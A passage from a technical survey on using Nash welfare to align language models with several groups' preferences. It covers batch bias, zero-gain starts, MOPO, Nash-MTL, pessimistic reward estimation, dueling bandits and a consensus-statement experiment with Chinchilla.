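| Each response | $\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_y \sum_g \log \delta_g$ | 0% | 1 |

The logarithm is concave, so moving it inside an average never raises the value. The response-level objective is therefore never higher than the prompt-level one, which is never higher than the one for all prompts together. The objective for all prompts together requires each group to gain on average, the prompt-level objective requires every group to gain on every prompt, and the response-level objective requires every response to beat the reference average for every group. No realistic language model meets the last requirement, so methods that multiply the groups' rewards separately for each response need rewards that are already positive, or an added constant.

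A product computed for each response is simple to train on because it is a reward function that ordinary RLHF can maximize, with no need to update weights on the groups' rewards during training. *GTAlign* (2025) uses such a product to combine the user's welfare with the model's.

Fan and colleagues argue for multiplying utilities at the finest level, which in their setting is an episode, or one complete run of a decision process. Suppose a policy tosses a coin to choose between giving two users utilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1). This looks fair on average, but every run leaves one user with nothing. They prefer a policy that always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. Their argument is persuasive when each person gets only one run, but less so for groups whose members ask a model thousands of questions.

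Fan and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for their version can get arbitrarily close to the best policy, even in a small, fully known environment. They start with the problem of dividing indivisible items among people, which is already known to be this hard, and rewrite it as a decision process that gives away one item per step. An efficient method does exist for the product of average rewards. The hardness comes from rewards that accumulate over many decisions, so it doesn't affect a language model that earns one reward per response. It could apply if a developer multiplied the groups' total rewards over a long conversation.

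### Why small batches bias the weights

A developer can only estimate a group's true gain from sampled responses. Even if the estimate is right on average, the group's weight, which is one over the estimate, is not. For example, if a true gain of 1 is estimated as 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the weights are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33 instead of 1.

If a reward has standard deviation $\sigma$, the true gain is $u$ and the batch has $n$ independent responses, then for reasonably small errors

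$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\hat u}\Big] \approx \frac{1}{u}\Big(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n u^2}\Big)$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and 400 responses, the weight is too high on average by 0.25% for a group that has gained 1, and by about 6% for a group that has gained 0.2. If the gain is only 0.1, about one batch in 44 produces a negative estimate of the gain. The weight then has the wrong sign, and the training step works against the group it should help most. More training steps don't cancel the bias, because it always favors the groups with small gains.

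*Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) proves that its gradient estimator has a bias of this kind. Ganesh and Aggarwal work out how the bias affects the number of samples needed. If the only condition is that the weights change at a bounded rate as the average rewards change, the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the batch size. Getting within $\epsilon$ of the best result then takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ samples, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ in ordinary reinforcement learning. If the function is smoother, the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/B$, and on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples are enough. The logarithm is smooth enough as long as every gain stays above a positive minimum.

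For less smooth functions, they use multilevel Monte Carlo. It usually computes the weights from a few samples. Occasionally it draws many more and scales up the difference between the estimate from all of them and the estimate from the first half. The average weight then equals what a very large batch would give, while the average number of samples grows only with the logarithm of that batch's size. However, the technique seems ill suited to gains over a reference policy, because it starts from a single-sample estimate, and one response can easily score below the reference average, which would make the weight negative.

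A running average of the gains over many batches is simpler, but the policy must change slowly enough for old estimates to stay relevant. Ganesh and Aggarwal also draw fresh samples for the gradient after estimating the average rewards. If they reused the same samples, a batch with unusually high rewards for one group would lower that group's weight in the same step that uses those high-scoring responses.

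The number of prompts in each batch matters as well as the number of responses. If a developer computes the weights from each batch separately, training favors policies that balance the groups within every batch. This is the prompt-level objective in the table when each batch has one prompt, and the product of overall averages when a single batch contains all the prompts. A small batch therefore adds noise and also moves training toward the prompt-level objective.

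### Starting from zero gain

Training normally starts at the reference policy. If the disagreement point is also the reference policy, every gain is exactly zero at the start, and the weights are one divided by zero. Using the raw product instead of its logarithm doesn't help. With two groups its gradient is

$$\big(U_2 - d_2\big)\nabla_\theta U_1 + \big(U_1 - d_1\big)\nabla_\theta U_2$$

which is zero when both gains are zero. The log objective gives an infinite push at the start, and the product gives none. In practice, sampling noise decides what happens. If the errors in the two estimated gains are independent, both estimates are positive in only about a quarter of first batches.

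One remedy is to replace the gain inside the logarithm by a smooth function that is always positive. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* uses

$$\log\Big(\varepsilon + \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\big(1 + e^{\kappa u}\big)\Big)$$

where $u$ is the gain, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant and $\kappa = 5$ in the experiments. For large gains, the inner function is almost equal to $u$. At zero gain it is about 0.14, so every group starts with a finite weight of about 3.6. This lets the second phase of that method begin exactly at its disagreement point. The experiments trained small networks to solve a physics equation and to generate images, not language models.

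Because the starting weights are equal, the first steps maximize a plain sum in whatever units the reward models use, so this remedy gives up scale invariance while the gains are small. It can also fail a group that falls far behind. The group's weight approaches 5 as its gain becomes negative, but the constant $\varepsilon$ eventually makes the weight fall. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the weight has fallen to half that level when the group is 2.4 units below its disagreement point, and it keeps dropping toward zero as the group falls further.

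Capping the weights avoids that failure. Each group's weight is the smaller of $1/u$ and a maximum $m$, or $m$ if the group's gain $u$ is zero or negative. This is equivalent to using the logarithm for gains above $1/m$ and a straight line below, so a group keeps the maximum weight until its gain exceeds $1/m$. A developer can measure each gain in standard deviations of that group's reward under the reference policy so that the cap doesn't depend on the reward's units.

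The third remedy is a warm start. The developer first trains on another objective until every group has a clear gain, then switches to the Nash weights. The best objective for this first stage would move the policy in the same direction as the Nash objective would near the reference policy. That direction has a simple form, even though the Nash weights grow without bound there.

### The first small step

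Suppose the KL penalty is strong, so that the best policy stays close to the reference policy. For a policy tilted by a score $s$, Lu and Jiang prove that each reward changes, to first order, in proportion to its covariance with that score. Here the score is $\sum_h \lambda_h r_h$ and the disagreement point is the reference policy, so the gains are

$$U_g(\pi) - U_g(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_h C_{gh}\lambda_h, \qquad C_{gh} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}(r_g, r_h)\big]$$

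The matrix $C$ records how the groups' rewards vary together when the reference policy answers the same prompt many times. At the Nash solution the left side equals $1/\lambda_g$, which gives one equation per group:

$$\lambda_g (C\lambda)_g = \beta$$

For two groups with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the equations are $\sigma_1^2\lambda_1^2 + C_{12}\lambda_1\lambda_2 = \beta$ and $\sigma_2^2\lambda_2^2 + C_{12}\lambda_1\lambda_2 = \beta$. Subtracting one from the other leaves $\sigma_1\lambda_1 = \sigma_2\lambda_2$. Each weight is therefore inversely proportional to the group's standard deviation, and the first step of Nash training is the same as adding the two standardized rewards. Each group's gain is

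$$\frac{1}{\lambda_g} = \sigma_g\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{\beta}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the rewards. Both groups gain the same number of standard deviations, and the gains vanish as the two groups' preferences become exact opposites.

*MO-GRPO* standardizes within each prompt, whereas these weights use one standard deviation per group for all prompts, always measured on the reference policy's responses.

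With three or more groups, the Nash weights differ from those given by standardizing each group's reward. Suppose three groups have rewards with the same variance, groups 1 and 2 have identical preferences, and group 3's reward is uncorrelated with theirs. The equations give group 3 a weight 1.41 times as large as that of each other group. Groups 1 and 2 together then have 1.41 times the influence of group 3, compared with twice its influence if the standardized rewards were simply added. Splitting a group in two therefore still increases its influence, but by less than under a sum.

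A developer can solve these equations before training begins by estimating $C$ from responses sampled from the reference policy, then finding the weights that minimize the convex function $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^\top C\lambda - \beta\sum_g\log\lambda_g$. If this function has no minimum, some positively weighted sum of the rewards is constant across the reference policy's responses to each prompt, so shifting probability among those responses cannot raise every group's expected reward.

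In this approximation, the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy is $G/(2\beta)$, which is about 0.1 for two groups with $\beta = 10$. The approximation is reliable only when $\beta$ is well above 1. For smaller $\beta$, it describes only the beginning of training.

A strong penalty also has a drawback. It keeps the policy near the reference policy, where the weights depend on $C$, and hence on every response that the reference policy gives, including bad ones. In the earlier example, which had no penalty, adding a response D that both groups would avoid didn't change the Nash choice.

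### MOPO: a series of weighted sums

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) introduces MOPO, a different algorithm for the same family of welfare functions that Zhong and colleagues use. Each function has a weight for each reward and an exponent $p$, which is 1 for the average, approaches 0 for the Nash product and approaches minus infinity for the minimum. The developer sets a target value $c$, and the target set contains every list of average rewards whose welfare is at least $c$. MOPO searches for the policy whose list of average rewards is closest to that set.

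In each round of training, the algorithm finds the policy that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards and averages the resulting reward list with those from earlier rounds. It then finds the point in the target set nearest to this average. The direction from the average to that point determines the weights for the next round. In the version with theoretical guarantees, the final model uses one of the rounds' policies, chosen at random. Apart from the error due to limited data, this model's shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

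When the rewards have equal weights, the direction pointing straight into the Nash target set from a point on its edge has components proportional to one over that point's coordinates. If the coordinates are gains, these are the same weights as in the gradient formula. In the example with A, B and C and a target product of 18, MOPO would choose A in the first round and B in every later round, so its average would approach B instead of cycling.

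The target is hard to set because nobody knows the best achievable value beforehand. If it is too low, many policies reach it and the method does not favor the best one. If it is too high, the method minimizes a straight-line distance, which depends on the units of the rewards. With a target of 40 instead of 18, the closest policy mixes some A into B, and with a very high target it is A, the utilitarian choice. MOPO also breaks scale invariance by subtracting the KL penalty from each reward before combining them.

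Its main advantage is cheap rounds. Suppose a developer has already trained one policy $\pi_i$ for each reward with the same KL penalty. For weights $d_i$ that sum to 1, the best policy for the weighted sum is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{d_i}$$

This follows from the exponential tilt. Changing the weights therefore requires no new training, although each response requires running all the separate policies.

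Xiong and Singh tested this practical version on a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. They used three existing reward models, for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, so the objectives were criteria and not groups of people. They ran seven rounds and estimated the average rewards from 100 training samples. They tested $p = 0.5$ and $p = -\infty$, but not the Nash case. The guarantee for their online version contains a factor of $1/p$, so it gives no finite bound as $p$ approaches 0.

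For $p = 0.5$, MOPO came closer to the target set than mixing the separate policies with fixed weights, but the difference was very small on one of the two pairs of rewards. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, MOPO's distance from the set was 0.015, against 0.103 for mixing. For harmlessness and humor, the distances were 0.720 and 0.723. A baseline that combined the rewards response by response did much worse, at 1.314 and 1.970 respectively. It replaced negative rewards with zero, which Xiong and Singh suggest may have left it with no gradient to follow. It also maximized a response-level objective, while the score measured average rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of MOPO's procedure.

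For $p = -\infty$, Xiong and Singh compared MOPO with MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues. MOPO's minimum reward was higher for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135) but lower for harmlessness and humor (1.097 against 1.146). They also tried serving two "groups" at once, but each group was a different rule for combining the same two rewards. MOPO came closer to satisfying both rules in seven of ten settings.

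### Nash-MTL: bargaining over each update

Nash-MTL applies the bargaining solution to single training steps. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, developed it for networks that learn several tasks at once. Let $v_i$ be the direction in parameter space that improves task $i$ fastest, with a length equal to its rate of improvement. A small update $\Delta$ then improves the task by about $v_i^\top\Delta$. Staying put improves nothing and serves as the disagreement point. Among all updates up to a certain length, the method takes the one that maximizes

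$$\sum_i \log\big(v_i^\top\Delta\big)$$

A longer update in a good direction helps every task, so the best one has the maximum length. The gradient of the sum must then point in the same direction as $\Delta$ itself, which means that $\Delta$ is proportional to $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, with weights that satisfy

$$\alpha_i \sum_j \big(v_i^\top v_j\big)\alpha_j = 1$$

This has the same form as the equation for the first small step, with inner products of gradients in place of covariances of rewards. Nash-MTL measures the size of a step by the distance between parameters, while the KL penalty measures it by the distance between response distributions. For two tasks, Nash-MTL scales both gradients to the same length and adds them. With more tasks, it raises a task's weight when the other gradients conflict with that task's gradient and lowers it when they align.

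Nash-MTL did well in its original experiments, which involved no language models. When one model was trained to predict 11 properties of molecules, minimizing the plain sum of the losses gave results on average 178% worse than training a separate model for each property. With Nash-MTL, the results were 62% worse. Minimizing the sum of the logarithms of the losses, which is also scale invariant but ignores how the gradients interact, gave results 78% worse, so scale invariance may account for much of the improvement. On ten simulated robot tasks, a single policy trained with Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as separate policies.

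The method needs one backward pass per task, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model with many groups. On the robot tasks, an episode of training took 40.7 seconds, compared with 7.3 seconds for the simplest shared model. Updating the task weights once every 100 steps cut this to 7.9 seconds but lowered the success rate to 87%.

Navon and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method approaches a point where no small step improves every task. There are usually many such points, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method approaches the one with the largest product of total gains.

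Lu and Jiang adapted Nash-MTL to language models. At every step, they computed a separate policy gradient for each reward, approximated the weights in 20 iterations starting from the previous weights, and capped each weight at 1,000. In mathematics, accuracy fell while conciseness and clarity improved. They also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on following instructions. The three rewards, computed by simple rules, were the share of checkable instructions a response satisfied, its word count up to 150 as a stand-in for helpfulness, and whether it was shorter than the running average.

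| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 ± 0.31 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |

The averages are similar, but Nash-MTL's helpfulness score varied about ten times as much over three runs. One likely reason is that scaling gradients to similar lengths amplifies weak and noisy ones. Under the plain sum, helpfulness had almost no covariance with the combined score, and the covariance was negative on 42% of training prompts.

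There may also have been little conflict for bargaining over the gradients to resolve. In the mathematics runs, the gradients of different rewards mostly did not conflict, and they became close to perpendicular as training went on. When all gradients are perpendicular, the Nash-MTL formula reduces to scaling each one to the same length and adding them.

Nash-MTL also differs from the Nash objective in that it raises a reward's weight when the reward levels off and its gradient shrinks, even if the reward has already improved a lot. The Nash objective keeps the weight low after a large gain. The disappointing results on language models are therefore evidence against rebalancing the gradients from scratch at every step, but only weak evidence about training on each group's total gain.

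## What happens when group rewards are learned from limited data?

Sampling more responses from a language model gives a more precise estimate of a group's gain as measured by that group's reward model. If the group supplied few comparisons, its reward model may be wrong, and more samples won't reveal the error. The Nash objective depends on percentage changes in each group's gain, so an error of a given size affects it more when the group's gain is small.

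### Errors count in proportion to the gain

An error of 0.2 in a group's estimated gain is 2% of a gain of 10 but 40% of a gain of 0.5. Suppose response X gives two groups gains of (10, 0), response Y gives them (0, 1), and the model can randomize between the two responses. Suppose also that one group's reward model scores the reference policy's responses 0.2 too high, which makes all of that group's gains look 0.2 too small. The table shows how often the model would then choose Y under each objective, where maximin maximizes the smallest gain.

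| Error | Utilitarian | Maximin | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91% | 50% |
| Group 1's gains look 0.2 too small | 0% | 89% | 49% |
| Group 2's gains look 0.2 too small | 0% | 93% | 60% |

The same error moves the Nash policy ten times as far when it concerns group 2. Group 1's true gain then drops by a fifth, from 5 to 4, while the true product falls by only 4%, from 2.5 to 2.4, because the product is nearly flat around its maximum.

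An error in the overall scale of a group's rewards does more harm when the objective is the sum of the groups' rewards than when it is Nash welfare, because the Nash choice doesn't depend on that scale.

Small gains are also harder to measure. With 400 comparisons of a single pair of responses, the standard error of the estimated Bradley-Terry reward difference is about 0.15 (8%) if the true difference is 2, and 0.10 (50%) if it is 0.2. Reducing the 50% error to 8% would take about 17,000 comparisons.

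### Choosing the policy with the best worst case

Zhong and colleagues designed an algorithm that accounts for this uncertainty. It starts from a pretrained model that turns each prompt and response into a list of $q$ numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, called features. Group $g$'s reward is a weighted sum of the features, $\theta_g^\top\phi(x,y)$, plus the constant $C_0$ that keeps all values positive.

Estimating thousands of reward weights separately for each group would take a lot of data. The algorithm therefore assumes that the groups differ in only a few ways, such as how much they value brevity, caution and formality. Group $g$'s weights are $\theta_g = U\alpha_g$, where the matrix $U$ contains $k$ directions shared by all groups and $\alpha_g$ holds the group's $k$ coefficients on those directions. The algorithm fits $U$ and every $\alpha_g$ together, so each group's comparisons help to estimate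 the shared directions, but each group keeps its own reward.

Next, it builds a confidence set for each group. The set contains every $\theta$ whose predictions are close enough to those of the estimate $\hat\theta_g$ on the pairs that the group judged:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\theta-\hat\theta_g)^\top z_{g,i}\big)^2} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

Here $z_{g,i}$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in the group's $i$-th comparison, and $\Gamma$ shrinks as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. If the group never judged poems, the set can contain weights that assign very different rewards to the same poem.

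The algorithm then scores each policy by the lowest Nash welfare that any combination of these weights allows, and picks the policy with the highest score:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_G} \; \prod_{g=1}^{G}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\theta_g^\top\phi(x,\pi(x)) + C_0\big]\Big)^{1/G}$$

The product rises with every group's value, so the minimum can be found one group at a time.

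For example, suppose a cautious policy has estimated values of (6, 3) for groups 1 and 2, each uncertain by 1. A bolder policy has estimated values of (9, 2.5), uncertain by 1 for group 1 and by 2 for group 2, whose members have judged few responses like the ones it produces. The bolder policy has the larger estimated product, 22.5 against 18. In the worst case, the cautious policy's values are (5, 2) and the bolder policy's are (8, 0.5), so the products are 10 and 4 and the algorithm picks the cautious policy. Maximizing the worst-case sum would still select the bolder policy, 8.5 against 7.

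This kind of pessimism affects groups unequally. In the example with X and Y, subtracting 0.2 from each group's gain raises the share of Y from 50% to 59%, because the deduction is a larger fraction of group 2's gain. A large $C_0$ weakens the effect.

The first version of the paper, from 2024, measured each party's reward relative to the lowest it could get on the same prompt, multiplied these rewards across parties, and averaged the products over prompts. The revised version uses $C_0$ in place of the lowest reward and averages each party's reward over prompts before multiplying.

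### What the guarantee covers

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true geometric mean of the groups' values and $\pi^*$ the policy that maximizes it. Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(k^2 + \frac{q\,k^2\log q}{G} + \log\frac{G}{\delta}\Big)}$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per group, so halving it takes four times as many. The term with $q$ is the cost of finding the shared directions, which the groups split among themselves. The last term is there because the confidence sets must hold for all groups at once.

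$C^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the responses that the best policy would give. It is the maximum across the groups, so if even one group never judged such responses, the guarantee is weaker for everyone.

The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards linear in known features, which rules out strategic answers. The comparisons must cover every direction in feature space, and the groups must differ enough to identify all $k$ shared directions. The theorem considers only deterministic policies, so its guarantee doesn't compare the result with randomized ones. If a group's preferences form a cycle, no reward function fits them. In that case, the paper replaces the Nash product with an equilibrium between policies based on the groups' average preferences.

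Two of the conditions are demanding for a language model. Each group must supply many more comparisons than there are features, so a representation with 4,096 features needs well over 4,096 comparisons from every group. Sharing directions also helps only with many groups. Fitting each group separately gives an error that grows with $q$ instead of $k^2 + q k^2 \log q / G$. With 4,096 features and three shared directions, the second expression is smaller only when there are more than about 75 groups, if the omitted constants are equal. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage to a developer with five or ten groups.

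Zhong and colleagues also prove that, for some problems, no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of $C\sqrt{k/n}$, where $C$ is a limit on $C^*$. Even with an unlimited number of groups, a gap of $\sqrt{k}$ remains between this lower bound and the upper bound. The proof gives every group the same preferences and data, so it shows that learning one reward is hard, not that disagreement makes the problem harder.

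A third theorem shows that the policy is approximately Pareto efficient, meaning that no other deterministic policy can raise one group's value by more than a fraction $\tau$ without making some group worse off. The bound on $\tau$ is about $G$ times the bound on the shortfall. The factor $G$ comes from the geometric mean and makes the guarantee weak for any one group when there are many. With 24 groups, a policy whose geometric mean is 1% below the best could still leave room to raise a single group's value by 27%, since $1.01^{24} = 1.27$.

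The utilitarian and maximin versions of the algorithm have the same bound, each measured against its own best policy. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice of welfare function mainly determines the social criterion and has little effect on how hard the rewards are to learn.

That conclusion depends on $C_0$. The bound on the error in the geometric mean is the average error in the groups' values multiplied by the ratio of the largest possible value to the smallest. The bounds for the sum and the minimum don't include this ratio. The same ratio caps the exchange rate between two parties. A smaller $C_0$ raises it, which weakens the guarantee. If a developer measures gains from the reference policy instead, the smallest gain can be close to zero, so the ratio has no upper limit and the theorem gives no guarantee.

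### A simulation with 24 parties

Zhong and colleagues tested the algorithm on an artificial problem with three states, standing in for prompts, and nine possible actions in each, standing in for responses. The 24 parties form three clusters of eight, and each cluster strongly favors a different response. A fourth response benefits everyone a little, four more are neutral, and everyone dislikes the ninth. Only three of the 24 features affect the true rewards.

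Every party compared the first eight responses with the ninth. Half the parties in each cluster supplied $n$ comparisons and the others $2n$, with $n$ ranging from 150 to 3,000. The team repeated each setting 100 times and searched all 729 deterministic policies.

The best Nash policy gives each cluster its favorite response to one of the three prompts, which yields average rewards of 0.83, 0.75 and 0.58. The utilitarian policy gives the first cluster its favorite response to every prompt, which yields 3.33, −0.42 and −0.58. With enough data, pooled comparisons favor the mild compromise on every prompt, which yields 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5.

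Two of the baselines pooled the data, one weighting every comparison equally and the other weighting every party equally. Neither closed its gap to the best policy with more data, but the gap is small in absolute terms. With $C_0 = 8.5$, the compromise has a Nash welfare of 9.17, compared with 9.22 for the best policy.

The third baseline fitted a separate reward for each party. It improved with more data but always did worse than the joint method. At 150 comparisons, the typical error in a party's reward differences was 0.399 for the joint method and 0.622 for separate fitting. At 3,000, the errors were 0.119 and 0.225. These figures isolate the benefit of shared directions. The baselines also left out the pessimistic step, so the comparison of final policies combines both effects, and the experiment can't show how much pessimism contributed.

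The policies trained for Nash welfare also came closer than the pooled ones to the best average and the best minimum. But the simulation didn't include policies trained for those two objectives, so it compares keeping parties separate with pooling them and doesn't show how training for Nash welfare compares with training for either of them. The simulation also didn't train a language model, which the paper leaves to future work.

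Choosing $\Gamma$ would also be harder in practice, because the theorem determines it only up to a constant and a developer has no true rewards to check candidate constants against. The team could make that check in the simulation, where the confidence sets covered all 24 parties in 99% of runs with a constant of 2.4.

### When each person answers only a few questions

A product with one factor per person protects scattered minorities, but it seems to require a reward for each person. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) shows a way to avoid this. It estimates the average logarithm of people's utilities from a few moments, which are population averages of the utilities, their squares, their cubes and so on. If every utility lies between $a$ and $b$, and $\kappa = b/a$, then $j$ moments give an error of at most

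$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}-1}{j+1}\Big(1-\frac{2}{\sqrt{\kappa}+1}\Big)^{j}$$

Two moments bring the bound down to 0.04 if the largest possible utility is four times the smallest, but it takes 14 if the largest is 100 times the smallest. The estimate again gets harder as the smallest utility approaches zero, and the method requires a positive lower limit on utility that is known in advance.

Another option is to find groups in the data. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulated 30 users who each labeled 50 or 100 clips of a simulated robot's movements. Its method repeatedly reassigns users to clusters while learning a reward for each cluster. This method achieved higher Nash, average and minimum welfare than methods that fit one reward to everyone. The result supports clustering when data are sparse, but giving each cluster its own reward avoids much of the conflict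 that arises when all groups share a single policy.

### Learning from users while serving them

The comparisons so far came from a fixed dataset. A deployed system can instead learn from its users' choices, but those users then receive the options it tries while learning, even when they are poor. The standard model of this problem is the dueling bandit, in which a learner repeatedly offers two options and observes only which one people prefer.

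In *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026) study a version of this problem with $K$ options and $G$ users who all judge every pair. They assume that each user has a favorite that beats any other option more than half the time. An option's score for a user is twice the probability that it beats the user's favorite, so the favorite scores 1 and an option that always loses to it scores 0. The goal is to find the lottery over options that maximizes the product of the users' expected scores.

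The scores have a fixed zero and a fixed maximum, but they still depend on how consistently people answer. If a user's favorite option has a Bradley-Terry reward 1 higher than another option's, the other option scores 0.54. If the same user answered more consistently and the difference doubled, that score would drop to 0.24, so users who answer less consistently look easier to satisfy.

Ahmed and Ghasemi measure performance by regret, the total shortfall in the product over $T$ rounds. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

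$$T^{2/3}\,\min(K,G)^{1/3}$$

To learn how much a user likes an option, the learner has to compare it with that user's favorite. In the hard cases, this favorite has no value to anyone else, so offering it makes the Nash product zero. Suppose about $m$ options are almost equally good, and one is better than the rest by $\epsilon$. Finding it takes about $m/\epsilon^2$ comparisons and adds regret of that order, while giving up the search adds about $\epsilon T$ over $T$ rounds. These two amounts are equal when $\epsilon = (m/T)^{1/3}$, which gives a regret of about $T^{2/3}m^{1/3}$.

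Two algorithms match the dependence on $T$, apart from logarithmic factors. One identifies every user's favorite, compares all options with these favorites, and then commits to the best lottery. The other keeps experimenting at a declining rate. With regret of order $T^{2/3}$, halving the average shortfall per round takes eight times as many rounds. When users report numerical rewards instead of comparisons, earlier algorithms achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for the same product, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

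Ahmed and Ghasemi conjecture that their lower bound extends to a family of welfare functions that includes the plain average, since the difficulty comes from having to offer each user's favorite. The slower rate may therefore have little to do with the Nash objective. A developer who collects comparisons from paid annotators before deployment avoids most of this loss, because users never receive the bad responses.

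In a simulation with ten users and ten options, the Nash algorithm that explores and then commits had about half the regret of a utilitarian algorithm, 202 against 405. It gave users 3% less utility on average but gave the worst-off user 50% more. The Nash algorithms also had the lowest regret on a dataset of 5,000 people's sushi rankings, where people were grouped into five or ten clusters and each cluster was treated as one user.

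These results use the raw product, which is tiny when there are many users. Ten users with scores of 0.5 have a product of about 0.001, so even large percentage errors add little to the regret. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to errors near zero. If nine users have a utility of 1 and the tenth has 0, the geometric mean is 0, but raising the tenth user's utility to 0.001 raises the mean to about 0.5. Ahmed and Ghasemi describe a result by Mengxiao Zhang and colleagues for numerical rewards, which shows that regret in the geometric mean grows as $T^{(G-1)/G}$ with $G$ users. With ten users, halving the average regret per round would take about 1,000 times as many rounds. Zhong and colleagues get a much better rate for the geometric mean because $C_0$ keeps every value away from zero.

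Wang and Xu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, also report slower learning under Nash welfare. Their agents share information over a changing network and receive rewards on several criteria. The regret bound is of order $T^{3/4}$ for Nash welfare and $\sqrt{T}$ for Pareto efficiency, a difference they attribute to fairness. But both are upper bounds, so a better Nash algorithm might narrow the gap. Pareto efficiency is also easier to achieve, since an option that excels on one criterion and fails on the rest can be Pareto efficient.

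"Nash regret" has another meaning in *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* by Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026), where the geometric mean runs over rounds instead of groups, as if a different person arrived each round and all shared the same reward function. A single round with an expected reward of zero would make the whole mean zero, so the algorithm is careful when exploring. Half the time it picks informative options, and half the time it draws from a mixture whose expected reward is at least $1/(q+1)$ of the best possible, where $q$ is the number of features. This keeps the average shortfall over $T$ rounds on the order of $q/\sqrt{T}$, the best achievable rate up to logarithmic factors. The same precaution wouldn't help the learner in Ahmed and Ghasemi's hard cases, where the only informative comparisons include an option that is worthless to everyone but one user.

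## How does it compare with utilitarian and maximin objectives in experiments?

Researchers can use Nash welfare as the training objective or as a score for models trained another way. A model has an advantage when it is scored by the same objective it was trained on. In the earlier example with policies P, Q and R, the utilitarian objective selects P, which scores highest by the average, and the Nash objective selects Q, which scores highest by the product. Both results follow from the definitions, so neither shows which policy is better.

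A result is more informative when an objective loses on its own score, because something other than the choice of objective must have had a larger effect, such as errors in the reward models, incomplete training or chance. This has happened in several experiments with language models.

### Choosing statements for groups of people

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) compared all three objectives in an experiment with people. It used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Participants in the UK were placed in groups of four or five, and each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. The model read the group's opinions and drafted 16 statements that the group might endorse. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each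 draft, based on that person's written opinion. A welfare function combined these predictions into one score per draft, and the group rated their agreement with the highest-scoring draft on a seven-point scale.

Bakker and colleagues varied only the welfare function, which was the average, product or minimum of the predicted agreement scores. They used each function to choose among finished drafts, not to train a separate policy. They then compared the winning drafts in pairs on the same three kinds of welfare, computed from people's actual ratings, for a total of nine comparisons.

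No objective won on its own score, as each would have if the method had worked as intended. Only one of the nine win rates differed reliably from 50%, and it favored the utilitarian drafts over the maximin drafts on minimum rating, the score that maximin is meant to maximize. That could easily be chance, since nine independent comparisons with no real differences would produce at least one such result 37% of the time.

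Bakker and colleagues suggest that the scores were too closely correlated for the objectives to produce different results. In their main experiment, choosing drafts by predicted average agreement raised the actual minimum agreement as well as the actual average. On about half of the questions, everyone in the group was on the same side before reading any draft. On 41% of the questions that divided the group, the utilitarian method produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. All three objectives tend to select a draft that pleases everybody.

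The objectives can favor different drafts only if the drafts differ in whom they satisfy. Suppose four people would rate one draft 7, 7, 6 and 3, and another 6, 6, 5 and 5. The first has the higher average, 5.75 against 5.5, and the second has the higher minimum. The Nash objective, which multiplies the ratings, barely distinguishes them, at 882 against 900. All 16 drafts came from one model that had read the same opinions. The team had tried to preserve a variety of stances by fine-tuning the model on drafts that people rated as well written, whether or not they agreed with them. Even so, the 16 drafts may not have included one that satisfied a lone dissenter at the majority's expense.

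The reward model may also have put maximin at a disadvantage. It learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person on the same question, so adding a constant to all of one person's scores on a question would fit the data equally well. Suppose two people's correct scores are (5, 2) for one draft and (3, 3) for another. Maximin should choose the second draft. If the reward model sets the second person's scores 3 points too high, they become (5, 5) and (3, 6), and maximin chooses the first. The average favors the first draft either way. Maximin is also more sensitive to noise because the minimum depends on a single prediction, while an average evens out errors across the group. These problems could explain why utilitarian drafts did better than maximin drafts even on the minimum.

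The test was probably too small to detect modest differences. Subtracting the participants in the study's other tests from its total number of evaluation participants suggests that about 290 people took part. With four questions per group, that makes roughly 250 comparisons for each pair of objectives, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

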